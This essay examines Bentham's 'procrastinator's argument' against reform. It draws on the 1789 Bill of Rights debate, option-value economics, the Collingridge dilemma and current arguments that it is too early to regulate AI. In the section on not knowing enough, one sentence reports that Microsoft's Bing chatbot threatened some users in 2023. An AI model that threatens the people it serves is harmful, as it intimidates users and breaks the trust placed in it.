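# Bentham's procrastinator's argument and the claim that it is too early to regulate AI

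## Bentham's argument and what makes it a fallacy

In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the name "procrastinator's argument" to the political objection that a proposal may be good but the time for it has not come. Its motto is "Wait a little, this is not the time." Bentham considered the objection a fallacy when the person making it offers no proof that the time is wrong, and he suspected that nearly everyone who used it wanted to defeat the proposal altogether. People still raise it against all kinds of reforms, and lately against rules for artificial intelligence and research into its safety. Whether they commit a fallacy depends on what exactly Bentham was objecting to, and his short chapter is less clear about that than it first appears.

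Bentham (1748–1832), the founder of utilitarianism, collected bad arguments, many of them from debates in the British Parliament. According to the philosopher Peter Singer (2015), he began the book in 1809 to expose the arguments that protected abuses such as "rotten boroughs", constituencies with so few voters that a landowner could in effect choose the member. By 1811 he had sorted nearly fifty types, but he never finished the book. His editor Étienne Dumont published a reworked version in French in 1816. Peregrine Bingham prepared the English edition of 1824. He appears on the title page only as "a friend", and he wrote in the preface that Bentham had no part in preparing it for the press. Philip Schofield's edition of Bentham's *The Book of Fallacies* (2015) was the first to follow the author's own order, and it restored a good deal of material.

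This history affects whether we should read an intention to evade into the argument. Bingham placed it in a part called "Fallacies of Delay" and said the object of the whole class was to postpone discussion "with a view of eluding it", which makes the intention to evade part of the fallacy. But Bingham took that class from Dumont. Bentham himself had sorted fallacies by who uses them (the party in office, the party out of office, or either) and then by the faculty or feeling on which they work. The table of contents of Schofield's edition of *The Book of Fallacies* therefore lists this one, as the "Procrastination-preacher's argument", among the fallacies that apply to "men's indolence and indifference". The Latin tag *ad socordiam*, an appeal to sluggishness, belongs to the same scheme and describes a weakness in the audience, whatever the speaker intends.

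### The chapter on waiting

Bentham begins by defining the procrastinator's argument as any form of words by which a speaker intimates that a proposed measure of relief comes too early, "without any proof being offered of the truth of such intimation". He adds two examples, "the want of requisite information, or the convenience of some preparatory measure". The grammar is loose, but the natural reading is that an objection proved on either of these grounds would not be a procrastinator's argument. A minister who merely remarks that more information would be welcome has used the argument, but one who shows that census results will be available in June, and that the tax under debate depends on them, has not.

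Bentham writes that people who say it is too early for a measure are hostile to it and "afraid or ashamed of being seen to be so". He says they pretend to approve of it and to differ only about timing. He even doubts whether anyone had ever raised the objection "whose wish it was not, that it should remain excluded for ever". H. A. Larrabee's 1952 edition weakens this from a claim about practically every case to a claim about many, since there the real wish is "only too often" to see the measure defeated. The clergyman and wit Sydney Smith had already weakened it to "commonly" in *Fallacies Of Anti-Reformers*, his essay on the book for the *Edinburgh Review*.

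Bentham compares the procrastinator's argument to a plea in abatement, which a defendant uses to stop a lawsuit on a point of form without addressing its merits. He thought only dishonest defendants used it, hoping to wear down the other side through "despair, impoverishment and lassitude". A call to wait can likewise defeat a proposal that nobody has refuted, because the proposer has to gather support again each time, while the objector only has to repeat the objection.

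In the passage that people remember, Bentham says that the properest day to remove a nuisance is the very first day on which anyone can be found to propose it, and that whoever opposes the removal on that day will, "if he dare", oppose it on every other. What is too soon today, he says, will be too late tomorrow. The argument depends mostly on the word "nuisance". If everyone agrees that a thing does harm and that removing it will end the harm, each day of waiting is a loss. But where the harm or the remedy is in doubt, as with many proposals, waiting may provide knowledge, and keeping the choice open until then has what economists call option value. Bentham already concedes something like this when he allows for missing information.

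Bentham also concedes that a supporter of a measure may have good reason to wait, and he calls the objection in that case "an expedient of unhappily necessary prudence". The people suffer from some abuse, but those who profit from it have kept them from seeing its cause, so they would meet the true remedy with indifference or suspicion. His example is the cost and delay of English justice. A reformer who acts before the public understands the cause may lose the only chance of reform. This is a real reason to wait, but it depends on a factual claim about public opinion that an opponent of the measure can make in the same words, so it needs proof as much as any other ground for delay.

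In 1908 the Cambridge classicist F. M. Cornford parodied the procrastinator's argument as the "Principle of Unripe Time", the rule that people should not do what they now think right because the right moment has not yet arrived.

### Two neighbouring objections

The procrastinator grants, or pretends to grant, that there is something to be done. A speaker who uses what Bingham's edition calls the quietist argument denies this, reasoning that since nobody complains, nobody suffers. Bentham answers that silence is poor evidence. Petitioning Parliament was expensive and troublesome, earlier complaints had achieved nothing, and complainants feared the resentment of powerful men. He adds that the same reasoning would rule out every precaution, since we could not put parapets on a bridge until enough accidents had "raised an universal clamour". Schofield's table of contents lists this argument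 against prevention as a separate chapter, the "Suffer-first" argument. The distinction matters because someone may wait either for injuries or for complaints, which come at different times, and people can be too frightened or too poor to complain.

Someone who uses the snail's-pace argument ("One thing at a time! Not too fast! Slow and sure!") agrees to begin a reform but insists that it be gradual. Bentham supposes that correcting an abuse takes six operations, all of them necessary. The gradualist allows one this session and another the next, by which time the matter has been forgotten. Bentham applies the same advice to a man who is ruining himself by keeping six racehorses. The man would spend the first year deciding which horse to give up, give it up the next year, and think no more about it.

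Bentham offers a useful test for this argument, which is to ask people who warn against haste to name the disaster they fear in the case at hand. They usually have a physical picture in mind, such as a carriage smashed by runaway horses or a ship capsized by too much sail. If they can name a corresponding disaster, Bentham allows that their argument is unanswerable, and they have no need of the word "gradual". He again makes an exception for a friend of reform, who may attack a dozen abuses one at a time so that their defenders do not unite, although he thinks this seldom works because the defenders are already united.

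### No proof, or a hidden wish

Bentham's chapter on waiting makes two complaints, one about the argument and one about the person making it. The first is that the speaker has given no proof that the time is wrong. The second is that the speaker wants to defeat the measure for good and says "later" because "never" would look bad. One fault can occur without the other, though Bentham writes as if they always came together. Speakers in the first US House of Representatives showed this in a debate recorded in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Debates in the US House of Representatives, Monday, 8 June 1789* (2025).

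James Madison moved that the House go into committee to hear his proposed amendments to the new Constitution, the proposals that led to the Bill of Rights. Several members asked to wait, and James Jackson of Georgia wanted to put the subject off until 1 March 1790, almost nine months away. He said the Constitution was "like a vessel just launched, and lying at the wharf", and that no prudent merchant tears the planking off a ship before he has seen how it sails. He also said that the House had not yet passed the bill for collecting customs duties, and that the government could not function without revenue. Jackson was against amendments, but his reasons for delay match Bentham's own two examples, missing information and a preparatory measure.

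The reasons differed in strength. Any member could check that the revenue bill was unfinished, but that supported a delay only until the bill passed, which might be weeks. The appeal to experience supported a longer delay, but Madison wanted amendments partly to quiet an anxiety that many constituents already felt, and members could learn of that anxiety without waiting to see how the Constitution worked in practice. John Page of Virginia added that delay was risky, because the House had been putting the subject off for six weeks and people who lost patience might turn to the state legislatures and demand a new constitutional convention. One can think Jackson lost this exchange, but he did not refuse to debate the question.

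Aedanus Burke of South Carolina also wanted to wait, though he thought amendments necessary. He asked the House first to settle the revenue law and establish a treasury department, and he pledged to raise the subject again himself if nobody else did. Benjamin Goodhue of Massachusetts said he would concur once the House finished its current business. Madison had earlier moved to postpone the subject for the same reason. These men supported the measure and gave a reason for delaying it, so neither of Bentham's complaints applies to them. Burke and Goodhue tied the delay to events that others could observe, so anyone could later hold them to it.

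Smith added a character missing from Bentham's chapter, the friend of improvement who has no reason for delay. These "feeble friends", he wrote, are waiting for an imaginary period of peace and prosperity in which oppressors will be delighted to give up oppressing. They are perfectly sincere, but they offer no evidence that such a period is coming. Smith thought the historical record counted against it, since almost all improvements had come after bitter resistance and in the middle of tumult. The remaining case is Bentham's stock figure, the hostile objector who gives no reason why later would be better.

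| | Gives a reason that others can examine | Gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the measure dead | Jackson in 1789 | Bentham's procrastinator |
| Wants the measure to pass | Burke and Goodhue in 1789 | Smith's "feeble friends" |

Both complaints apply to the procrastinator and neither applies to Burke, so only the other two cases can show which complaint makes the argument a fallacy. If it is the hidden wish, the House could have ignored Jackson's ship and his revenue bill, and Smith's feeble friends did nothing wrong. If it is the missing proof, Jackson deserved an answer and the feeble friends deserved a challenge. The second result is much more sensible. It also fits Bentham's definition of the argument, which is about proof, and his general account of fallacy, which covers any discourse tending to produce error "with or without design".

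Bentham gives a further reason for it elsewhere in the book. Among the fallacies of danger he lists the "imputation of bad motive", the inference that a measure must be bad because its proposer has bad reasons for wanting it. He objects that motives are "hidden in the human breast", and that it would be absurd to reject a beneficial measure because of its author's motives. The same must hold for an objection to a measure. If the revenue bill really had to come first, it had to come first whatever Jackson hoped for. Yet in the chapter on waiting, Bentham says a serious refutation is "ill bestowed" on the procrastinator, because the objection lies in the will and not in the judgment. Read on its own, that sentence comes very close to the inference he condemns.

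Bentham partly supplies a way to make the two passages agree. He tells opponents who use irrelevant arguments against a measure in place of direct ones that doing so "contributes to prove that you yourselves regard it as a good one". On this view, we infer a speaker's motive after looking for proof of his claim and finding none. The motive explains why he offered only a bare phrase, but inferring it cannot replace looking for the proof. The explanation can also be wrong. Near the end of the book, Bentham admits that many a "well-meaning man" has mistaken such fallacies for sound arguments, which is hard to reconcile with his doubt that anyone who used the procrastinator's argument was ever sincere.

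### Reading Jackson's mind

Some modern scholars nevertheless include the hidden wish in the definition. In *Reinstating and Defining Ad Socordiam as an Informal Fallacy*, the linguist Juhani Rudanko (2009) applies Bentham's Latin label, *ad socordiam*, to a speaker who pretends to be basically in favour of a measure but proposes to postpone it in order to defeat it. His main example is Jackson's motion.

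Rudanko's analysis distinguishes first-order intentions, which are about the world (for instance, to get a debate postponed), from second-order intentions, which are about first-order ones (for instance, that the audience should recognise them). It also distinguishes overt intentions, which the speaker wants the hearers to recognise, from covert ones, which he does not. In Rudanko's reconstruction, Jackson had an overt intention to postpone the amendments so that the Constitution could have a fair trial, and a covert intention to use the postponement to defeat them. Both led to the same motion, so no one can tell from the motion alone which intention was behind it. Rudanko calls this variety the "fair-trial" *ad socordiam* and notes that it suits cases where someone wants to block a change to a new law.

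Rudanko offers several pieces of evidence for the covert intention. Jackson was a Federalist, and most Federalists disliked the idea of amendments. His biographer called him the "chief opponent" of the first efforts to amend the Constitution. Goodhue and Madison both said during the debate that he was against the whole project, and Jackson did not contradict them when he spoke again that day, although he had every opportunity to. Rudanko concedes that none of this is conclusive and that a lost letter could still turn up and change the conclusion. He defends the method by arguing that we all infer intentions from behaviour and context, and that an analyst with a full enough record can do so about as well as the people who were in the room. Rudanko and Rickman, in *A manipulative technique in a congressional debate*, argue again that covert intentions are a legitimate object of study.

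The evidence shows that Jackson was hostile, but it is much weaker on concealment, which the definition also requires. Goodhue said it was "perfectly right" for Jackson to propose the distant date, "because he is opposed to the consideration of amendments altogether", and Madison said much the same. If two colleagues could mention his opposition in passing within minutes, it was not much of a secret. Jackson had just challenged the House to name one change that was certainly an improvement. Later that day, according to the debate records of the Quill Project, he told members that he was "against inserting a declaration of rights in the constitution". His failure to contradict Goodhue and Madison therefore needs no special explanation, because what they had said was true.

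Rudanko allows that Jackson may only have wanted to avoid giving his aim prominence. That is believable, since Jackson said he would not oppose amendments to gratify other states if experience supported them, but the same is true of much ordinary advocacy. Jackson looks more like an open opponent who used a timing argument alongside others. He did not get the nine-month delay he wanted. The House took up Madison's proposals on 13 August 1789, according to George Washington University's account of the debate.

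Even an opponent who names a date may be acting in bad faith. In his chapter on artful diversion, Bentham describes an opponent who promises to propose his own measure in the next session, finds when the session opens that it is not ready, and introduces it just as the session closes, so that he keeps his promise but nothing gets done.

### False haste

Rudanko (2013), in *Identifying a new type of fallacy in political discourse*, describes the reverse trick, which he calls *ad urgentiam*, in which a speaker uses an excuse to cut off reasonable discussion and get a measure approved quickly. His example is the Sedition Act of 1918, a wartime bill with penalties of up to twenty years in prison for, among other things, "disloyal, profane, scurrilous" language about the American form of government, the flag or the armed forces.

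On 4 April 1918 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts asked the Senate to postpone the bill for one day. He had first heard of it the day before, and he thought a long amendment from the Judiciary Committee was "rather sweepingly and loosely drawn" and open to abuse. Lee Slater Overman of North Carolina, who was managing the bill, objected because a sale of war bonds would begin on 6 April and the government wanted the House to be able to act by then. Lodge replied that the bill was not essential to the sale, because the country had already placed two large loans without it and could place another. Overman did not dispute this, but said that mobs were attacking people all over the country because Congress had passed no adequate law, that western states had gone further on their own, and that the committee had been unanimous.

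Rudanko reads the bond sale as a pretext and thinks Overman wanted the law whether or not there was a sale to protect. He points out that Overman had backed a press censorship provision a year earlier, in 1917. That alone proves little, since a senator can want a law for years and also honestly believe that it is urgent this week. Overman's change of reasons is better evidence, because he kept demanding speed on another ground after Lodge had removed the ground for the deadline. An observer can see this in the record without a theory of Overman's private intentions. Calls for delay can be tested the same way, by checking whether the requested date moves when the stated reason is removed. Goodhue had told the House in advance that his date would move. Jackson's date of 1 March had no connection with the revenue bill.

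Rudanko also considers whether Lodge himself was guilty of *ad socordiam*, but dismisses the idea because he asked for only a day. The length of a delay is a fair clue, but even a day can defeat a measure at the end of a session, and nine months can be harmless when nothing is at stake. Lodge's better defence is that he named the amendment he had not had time to study, explained what might be wrong with it, and asked for as long as it would take to read. That clears him under Bentham's definition, although Bentham's rule about the nuisance, applied literally, would have required the Senate to vote at once, since Overman too was offering to remove what he called an evil.

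## When waiting for information is the right choice

Lodge asked the Senate to wait a day because he expected to know more by then. Bentham's definition allows such a request, but he never explained how much delay missing information can justify. Economists took up that problem in the 1970s, starting with decisions about building on land that cannot be restored afterward.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness whose future value is uncertain. A developer who waits can still build later, but one who builds now cannot restore the wilderness if people come to prize it. Preservation therefore has an extra value, called option value, as long as someone will learn more in the meantime. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved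 that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Both results apply to all-or-nothing choices and do not always hold when a planner can choose how much to build.

The same reasoning applies to a firm that cannot recover the money it puts into a factory. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) concluded that a firm should commit to a project only when delaying it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach to business investment in a 1994 book.

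### A worked example

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule for a new technology. The rule costs C = 40, and the technology has a probability p = 0.5 of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do harm H = 100, all of which the rule would prevent. If it is safe, the rule achieves nothing. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Acting now is worth pH − C = 10, so a legislature that had to make a final decision today should pass the rule. But suppose it can wait for an inquiry that will reveal whether the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, a share d of the harm will happen during the wait. If the technology proves safe, the legislature passes no rule and saves the cost C. If it proves dangerous, the legislature passes the rule and prevents the rest of the harm. Waiting is then worth p[(1 − d)H − C] = 30 − 50d, which is more than acting now is worth if d is below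 0.4. If d is 0.1, for example, waiting is worth 25.

Waiting saves 20 on average, because it avoids a useless rule in the half of cases where the technology is safe. It also allows harm in the other half, which averages 5 when d is 0.1, so the net gain is 15. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that economists have used "option value" for both kinds of number. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version measures what learning is worth to someone who waits (here 20). Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of waiting when one will learn (here 15), and only this net value can determine whether to wait.

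If the inquiry finds nothing, the legislature faces the same even odds later, with less harm left to prevent. Passing the rule then is worth 10 − 50d and never passing it is worth nothing, so in this case waiting is never better than passing the rule now. If the inquiry has an even chance of finding the truth, waiting is worthwhile only if d is below 0.2.

The legislature may also fail to act after the inquiry has shown danger. If the probability of that is w, waiting is worth (1 − w)(30 − 50d), and with d at 0.1 it beats acting now only if w is below 0.6. For Bentham's procrastinator, who wants to defeat the measure, w is near 1, so in his case the inquiry is almost worthless whatever it finds. Motives are therefore relevant to the argument, because the hostility of a speaker who will vote later is evidence about w. Lobbying or a crowded timetable can also raise w without anyone acting in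 bad faith.

So far the rule has been permanent. Suppose instead that the legislature can repeal it once the technology proves safe, and so bears only a share k of the rule's cost. Acting now is then worth 30 − 20k. If k is 0.2, acting now is worth 26, slightly more than the 25 from waiting when d is 0.1. On average, the legislature loses 4 to a needless rule if it acts now and 5 to harm if it waits.

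Except in the variations on the inquiry, the example assumes perfect learning. It ignores discounting, which gives later costs and benefits less weight than present ones. It also assumes that the information arrives whether or not the rule is in force, and repeal depends on this. If people can discover whether a technology is dangerous only by using it, and the rule stops them from using it, nobody will find out that the rule is needless. The figure for acting now then falls back to 10. A rule that made manufacturers report accidents would instead bring the information sooner.

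### When the technology is the irreversible step

Option value belongs to whichever choice is easier to undo, which may be either regulating or waiting. The OECD points out in its account of cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as when firms buy equipment that has only one use. The harm a policy would prevent can also be irreversible. A government that limits pollution to protect an ecosystem can lift the limit if it later learns that the ecosystem has little value, but if it waits and the ecosystem dies, it will learn the ecosystem's value too late to save it.

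Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a case of this kind. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. In their example, schools might be unable to remove language models even after learning that they harm students. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Society learns by watching, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

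In this model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, and typically to speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. In one numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, a coming disaster takes twenty years on average to arrive, and half the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot return to the old one. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The model favours slower adoption of the faster-growing technology because its potential damage also grows faster, while a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie in the future. This holds only if the damage would be large; if it would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

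Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time. So they use the value of waiting for information to justify an early rule. The figure of 40 to 60 years deserves little weight, since they stress that nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs. The result also depends on their assumption that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

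Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced that assumption with "learning by doing". In his two-period model, harm can be discovered only where people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose, again as an illustration, that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if harmful, damage of 3. A planner who could never learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below one third. That threshold rises to one half if the planner can try AI everywhere, see the result and withdraw it if it proves harmful.

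The table gives Gans's general results for how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. An "optimist" is a planner who expects the benefits to exceed the damage, based on present evidence.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| People learn without use | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

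Whether waiting is the right choice depends on the harm. Gans notes that drugs are commonly tested before sale, whereas a social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change people's behaviour once it is widely used. Someone who opposes an early rule because "we need experience first" is claiming both that only use will reveal the harm and that we can still withdraw the technology afterwards. The second claim is often harder to prove.

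Small-scale experiments can also provide experience without wide use, and Gans recommends them in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) while it is still possible to limit the damage. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), he finds that making firms liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance, because they then consider possible harm when choosing what to develop. But firms will do that only if they expect to be liable, which is a reason to settle liability early.

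### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a technology that could in principle be withdrawn tends to become harder to withdraw with time. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to control while its effects are unknown, but hard to control once they are known. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that the effects are hard to learn early because a young technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only when people use it on a large scale. By then other technologies depend on it, so changing it means changing many of them too.

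Nuclear power is an example of an early choice that became expensive to reverse. According to Gans, heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But light-water reactors were used in nuclear submarines, and private companies then invested in the same design for power stations. Other designs fell behind, which made switching expensive.

In the worked example, this kind of entrenchment makes a later rule cost more than an early one. With d at 0.1, the cost could rise from 40 to 70 before waiting lost its advantage, so the dilemma does not show that early rules are always better. But anyone who calls for delay has to count both the rising cost of control and the harm done in the meantime.

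Collingridge considered the effects of a new technology unpredictable, so he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping the ability to control a technology after it is in wide use. The advice also works for rules, and later proposals for adaptable AI rules take a similar approach. A rule that is easy to repeal has a low k, which in the example was enough to make acting first the better choice. But flexibility takes planning, since Collingridge also found that competition, long lead times and large scale make a mature technology hard to change.

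### How often early rules prove needless

If early rules usually turned out to be mistakes, the general case for waiting would be strong. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of needless health and environmental regulation in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist.

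| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Science still unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm raised, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against one risk created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

This is damaging to the critics, whose examples of needless alarm included acid rain, the ozone layer, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. It is much weaker evidence about early rules in general. Hansen and Tickner started from complaints, most of which came from four works, rather than from a sample of early rules, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which early rules prove needless. Some of the unsettled cases may yet prove to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner would also count a rule as a response to a real risk even if it cost far more than the small harm it prevented, and many people who complain of over-regulation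 have such rules in mind.

The Scientific Alliance, in a hostile article for the Cambridge Network, called the confidence threshold subjective and objected to the verdict of "unsettled" on genetically modified crops. It also complained that the MMR vaccine scare was classed as unsettled, but Hansen and Tickner had listed it among the alarms that led to no regulation. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. Their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings still goes further than a list of complaints can support.

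Two of the four false alarms did not lead to restrictions on a product. They led to extra planting of corn in 1971 against an expected blight and mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. The other two were a warning label on saccharin and the reluctance of American regulators to allow irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught". That was true of swine flu, but doubts about irradiated food arose in the late 1960s and new approvals resumed only in the 1980s, so it is not safe to assume that a needless rule will be short-lived.

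### Four questions for a call to wait

The swine flu episode also included a sensible proposal to wait. Early in 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and most members of a federal advisory committee wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would still have meant paying for the vaccine, but it would have delayed the injections, which were irreversible.

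The government went ahead, and about 40 million Americans received the vaccine. The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease that was more common among the vaccinated. The outcome does not prove that the committee was wrong, since it could not know that the virus would disappear. But the proposal to store the vaccine shows what a person who calls for waiting should be able to answer:

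1. What information is missing? The committee did not know whether the virus would spread beyond Fort Dix.
2. How will it come, and by when? Reports of new cases would show this by the next flu season.
3. What decision would it change? It would determine whether to inject some 200 million people. If officials would have gone ahead (or refused) whatever the reports showed, there was no point in waiting for them.
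4. What is lost meanwhile? Distributing the vaccine takes time, and in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before massive outbreaks began.

There were good answers to the first three questions about the proposal, and the case against it depended on the fourth. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few committee members reportedly discussed the proposal during a break and decided that too many people might fall ill before the stored vaccine reached them. According to the minutes, the full committee never really discussed it.

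## The claim that it is too early to regulate AI

People who say it is too early to regulate AI may mean that nobody knows enough to write good rules, that nobody has shown a harm that needs new law, or that rules written now will fit badly and be hard to remove. These claims are independent, and each needs its own proof.

### Not knowing enough

In *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, the mathematician and economist Michael Edesess (2026) gives a plain version of the argument from ignorance. He argues that people may be unable to foresee AI's dangers until they occur, and that writing rules against a danger nobody can describe is futile. He also argues that industry standards are more flexible than government rules, and that the industry knows its own technology best. He therefore wants an industry consortium to set standards while governments watch. Government rules might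 follow once there is more experience, perhaps at the consortium's request.

Edesess's main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 technology firms so that they could fix the flaws first. He doubts that anyone could have written a regulation requiring this. He may be right about a rule that specific, but the good outcome depended on one company's choice. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, that releasing a similarly capable model without warning would probably have been legal.

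Edesess's argument does poorly on the four questions. The missing information is what dangers AI will bring, and nobody will ever know all of them. He gives no date for ending the wait, and the only event he mentions that might end it is a request from the industry, though he admits that such lobbying can be self-serving. On what is lost by waiting, he says that a danger like Mythos may leave little time for regulation to take effect, which is a reason to prepare before the next one.

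*Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, by an engineer who publishes as prof serious (2026), makes a more careful version of the claim. It accepts rules against failures that have a credible technical basis, and objects only to rules that rest on conjecture. Such a rule may restrict the experiments that would show whether it is needed, as in Gans's model of learning by doing. The paper proposes an observatory with access to data on AI use and to reports of accidents and near misses, and with a direct route to bodies that can change a system or restrict its use. Those bodies could act on a near miss or a test result before anyone was hurt.

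This answers most of the four questions, since it explains what to look for, how to find it and who would act. But such an observatory would probably need new law to work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what caused them. A body that can demand such a report, or restrict the product, is a regulator. The author is therefore arguing that one kind of rule is already needed, even if it is too early for another.

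Casper and colleagues explicitly distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. By Casper and colleagues' count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of fifteen such measures fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute. Casper and colleagues are somewhat too relaxed about the burden of these measures. Registering a model may be only paperwork, but their list also includes risk assessments by independent outsiders, which could be expensive and slow.

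The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is much milder for a duty to report than for a ban or a licence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that governments could greatly help researchers by setting up reporting systems for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

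### No harm shown

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a three-paragraph statement called "We Must Act Now". They said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, displacing many workers. They wrote that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand this and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI so that it complements people. The statement soon had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

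The economist John Cochrane replied on X that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He gave his reasons at more length on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank:

1. Markets usually work, so anyone who wants to regulate should identify a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail.
2. The signatories have identified no such failure. Unemployment is low, and earlier inventions created more jobs than they destroyed.
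3. If AI does cause problems, people can deal with them as they appear, as they did with airline safety.
4. Early rules have costs of their own. A regulator who must approve models may censor them, and established companies may use the rules to keep out competitors.

Cochrane relies on employment figures and not on an absence of complaints, so his argument differs from Bentham's quietist argument. He also states explicitly who bears the burden of proof. His third step is closer to the "Suffer-first" argument. It is defensible for jobs, because losses show up in regular statistics and governments can help the unemployed. But he takes the same view of dangers such as cyberattacks, which he compares with those of early aeroplanes. Cyberattacks involve an easily identified market failure, because the victim neither bought nor sold the model, and so neither the buyer nor the seller has to bear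 the loss. Cochrane could still question whether a given rule would help, but he could not deny that there is a problem to fix.

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) thinks AI is a severe security threat that requires action now, but that doing nothing may be right for the economy. Employment rates for people aged 20–24 and 25–54 were about the same as before ChatGPT. Fortune (2026), however, reported that some occupations exposed to AI were shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year while the labour market as a whole looked stable, though economists disagreed about how to measure exposure. The information Cochrane wants is therefore becoming available, but he does not say what figure would change his mind.

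Bentham's demand for proof also applies to calls for haste, so it is fair to ask whether the statement itself shows false haste. It does not fit Rudanko's *ad urgentiam*, because it names no measure and does not cut off debate. Noah Smith complains that it names nothing at all, and he fears that the organisers will later publish specific policies and the public will assume that everyone who signed the statement supports them. His fear is a reason not to sign, but it is a guess about what the organisers and the public will do, so it is not evidence of a trick.

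Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, did give a reason to hurry. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the press release for the statement, he said that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Because institutions take time to build, this is a reason to start building them early, but it doesn't show how they should steer AI. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, wants to direct AI away from replacing workers. Noah Smith replies that inventors have never been able to predict whether an invention will replace workers or complement them.

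Andrew McAfee, who has long written about technology with the statement's lead organiser, Erik Brynjolfsson, also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* he rewrote the statement's last sentence to ask for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" instead of steering. Korinek's reason supports this version at least as well as the original. One of McAfee's readers objected that Congress had still done nothing about the harm social media does to children. McAfee's and Cochrane's arguments both require the probability of such inaction (w in the worked example) to be low.

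Other opponents of early rules ask for scientific evidence of harm. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, partly because there was little evidence that such models cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure, and that companies choose what to disclose. A clean safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

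Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They print Lofgren's words next to a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages do sound alike, but someone with a good reason to wait would use much the same words, so the resemblance cannot show that Lofgren was wrong or insincere. Their criticism of another article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, is better. The article sets four milestones for researchers and policymakers, which Casper and colleagues say are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. They add that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not refute it. The article asks for strong evidence only before "highly committal"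 policies, so it does not rule out the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues want.
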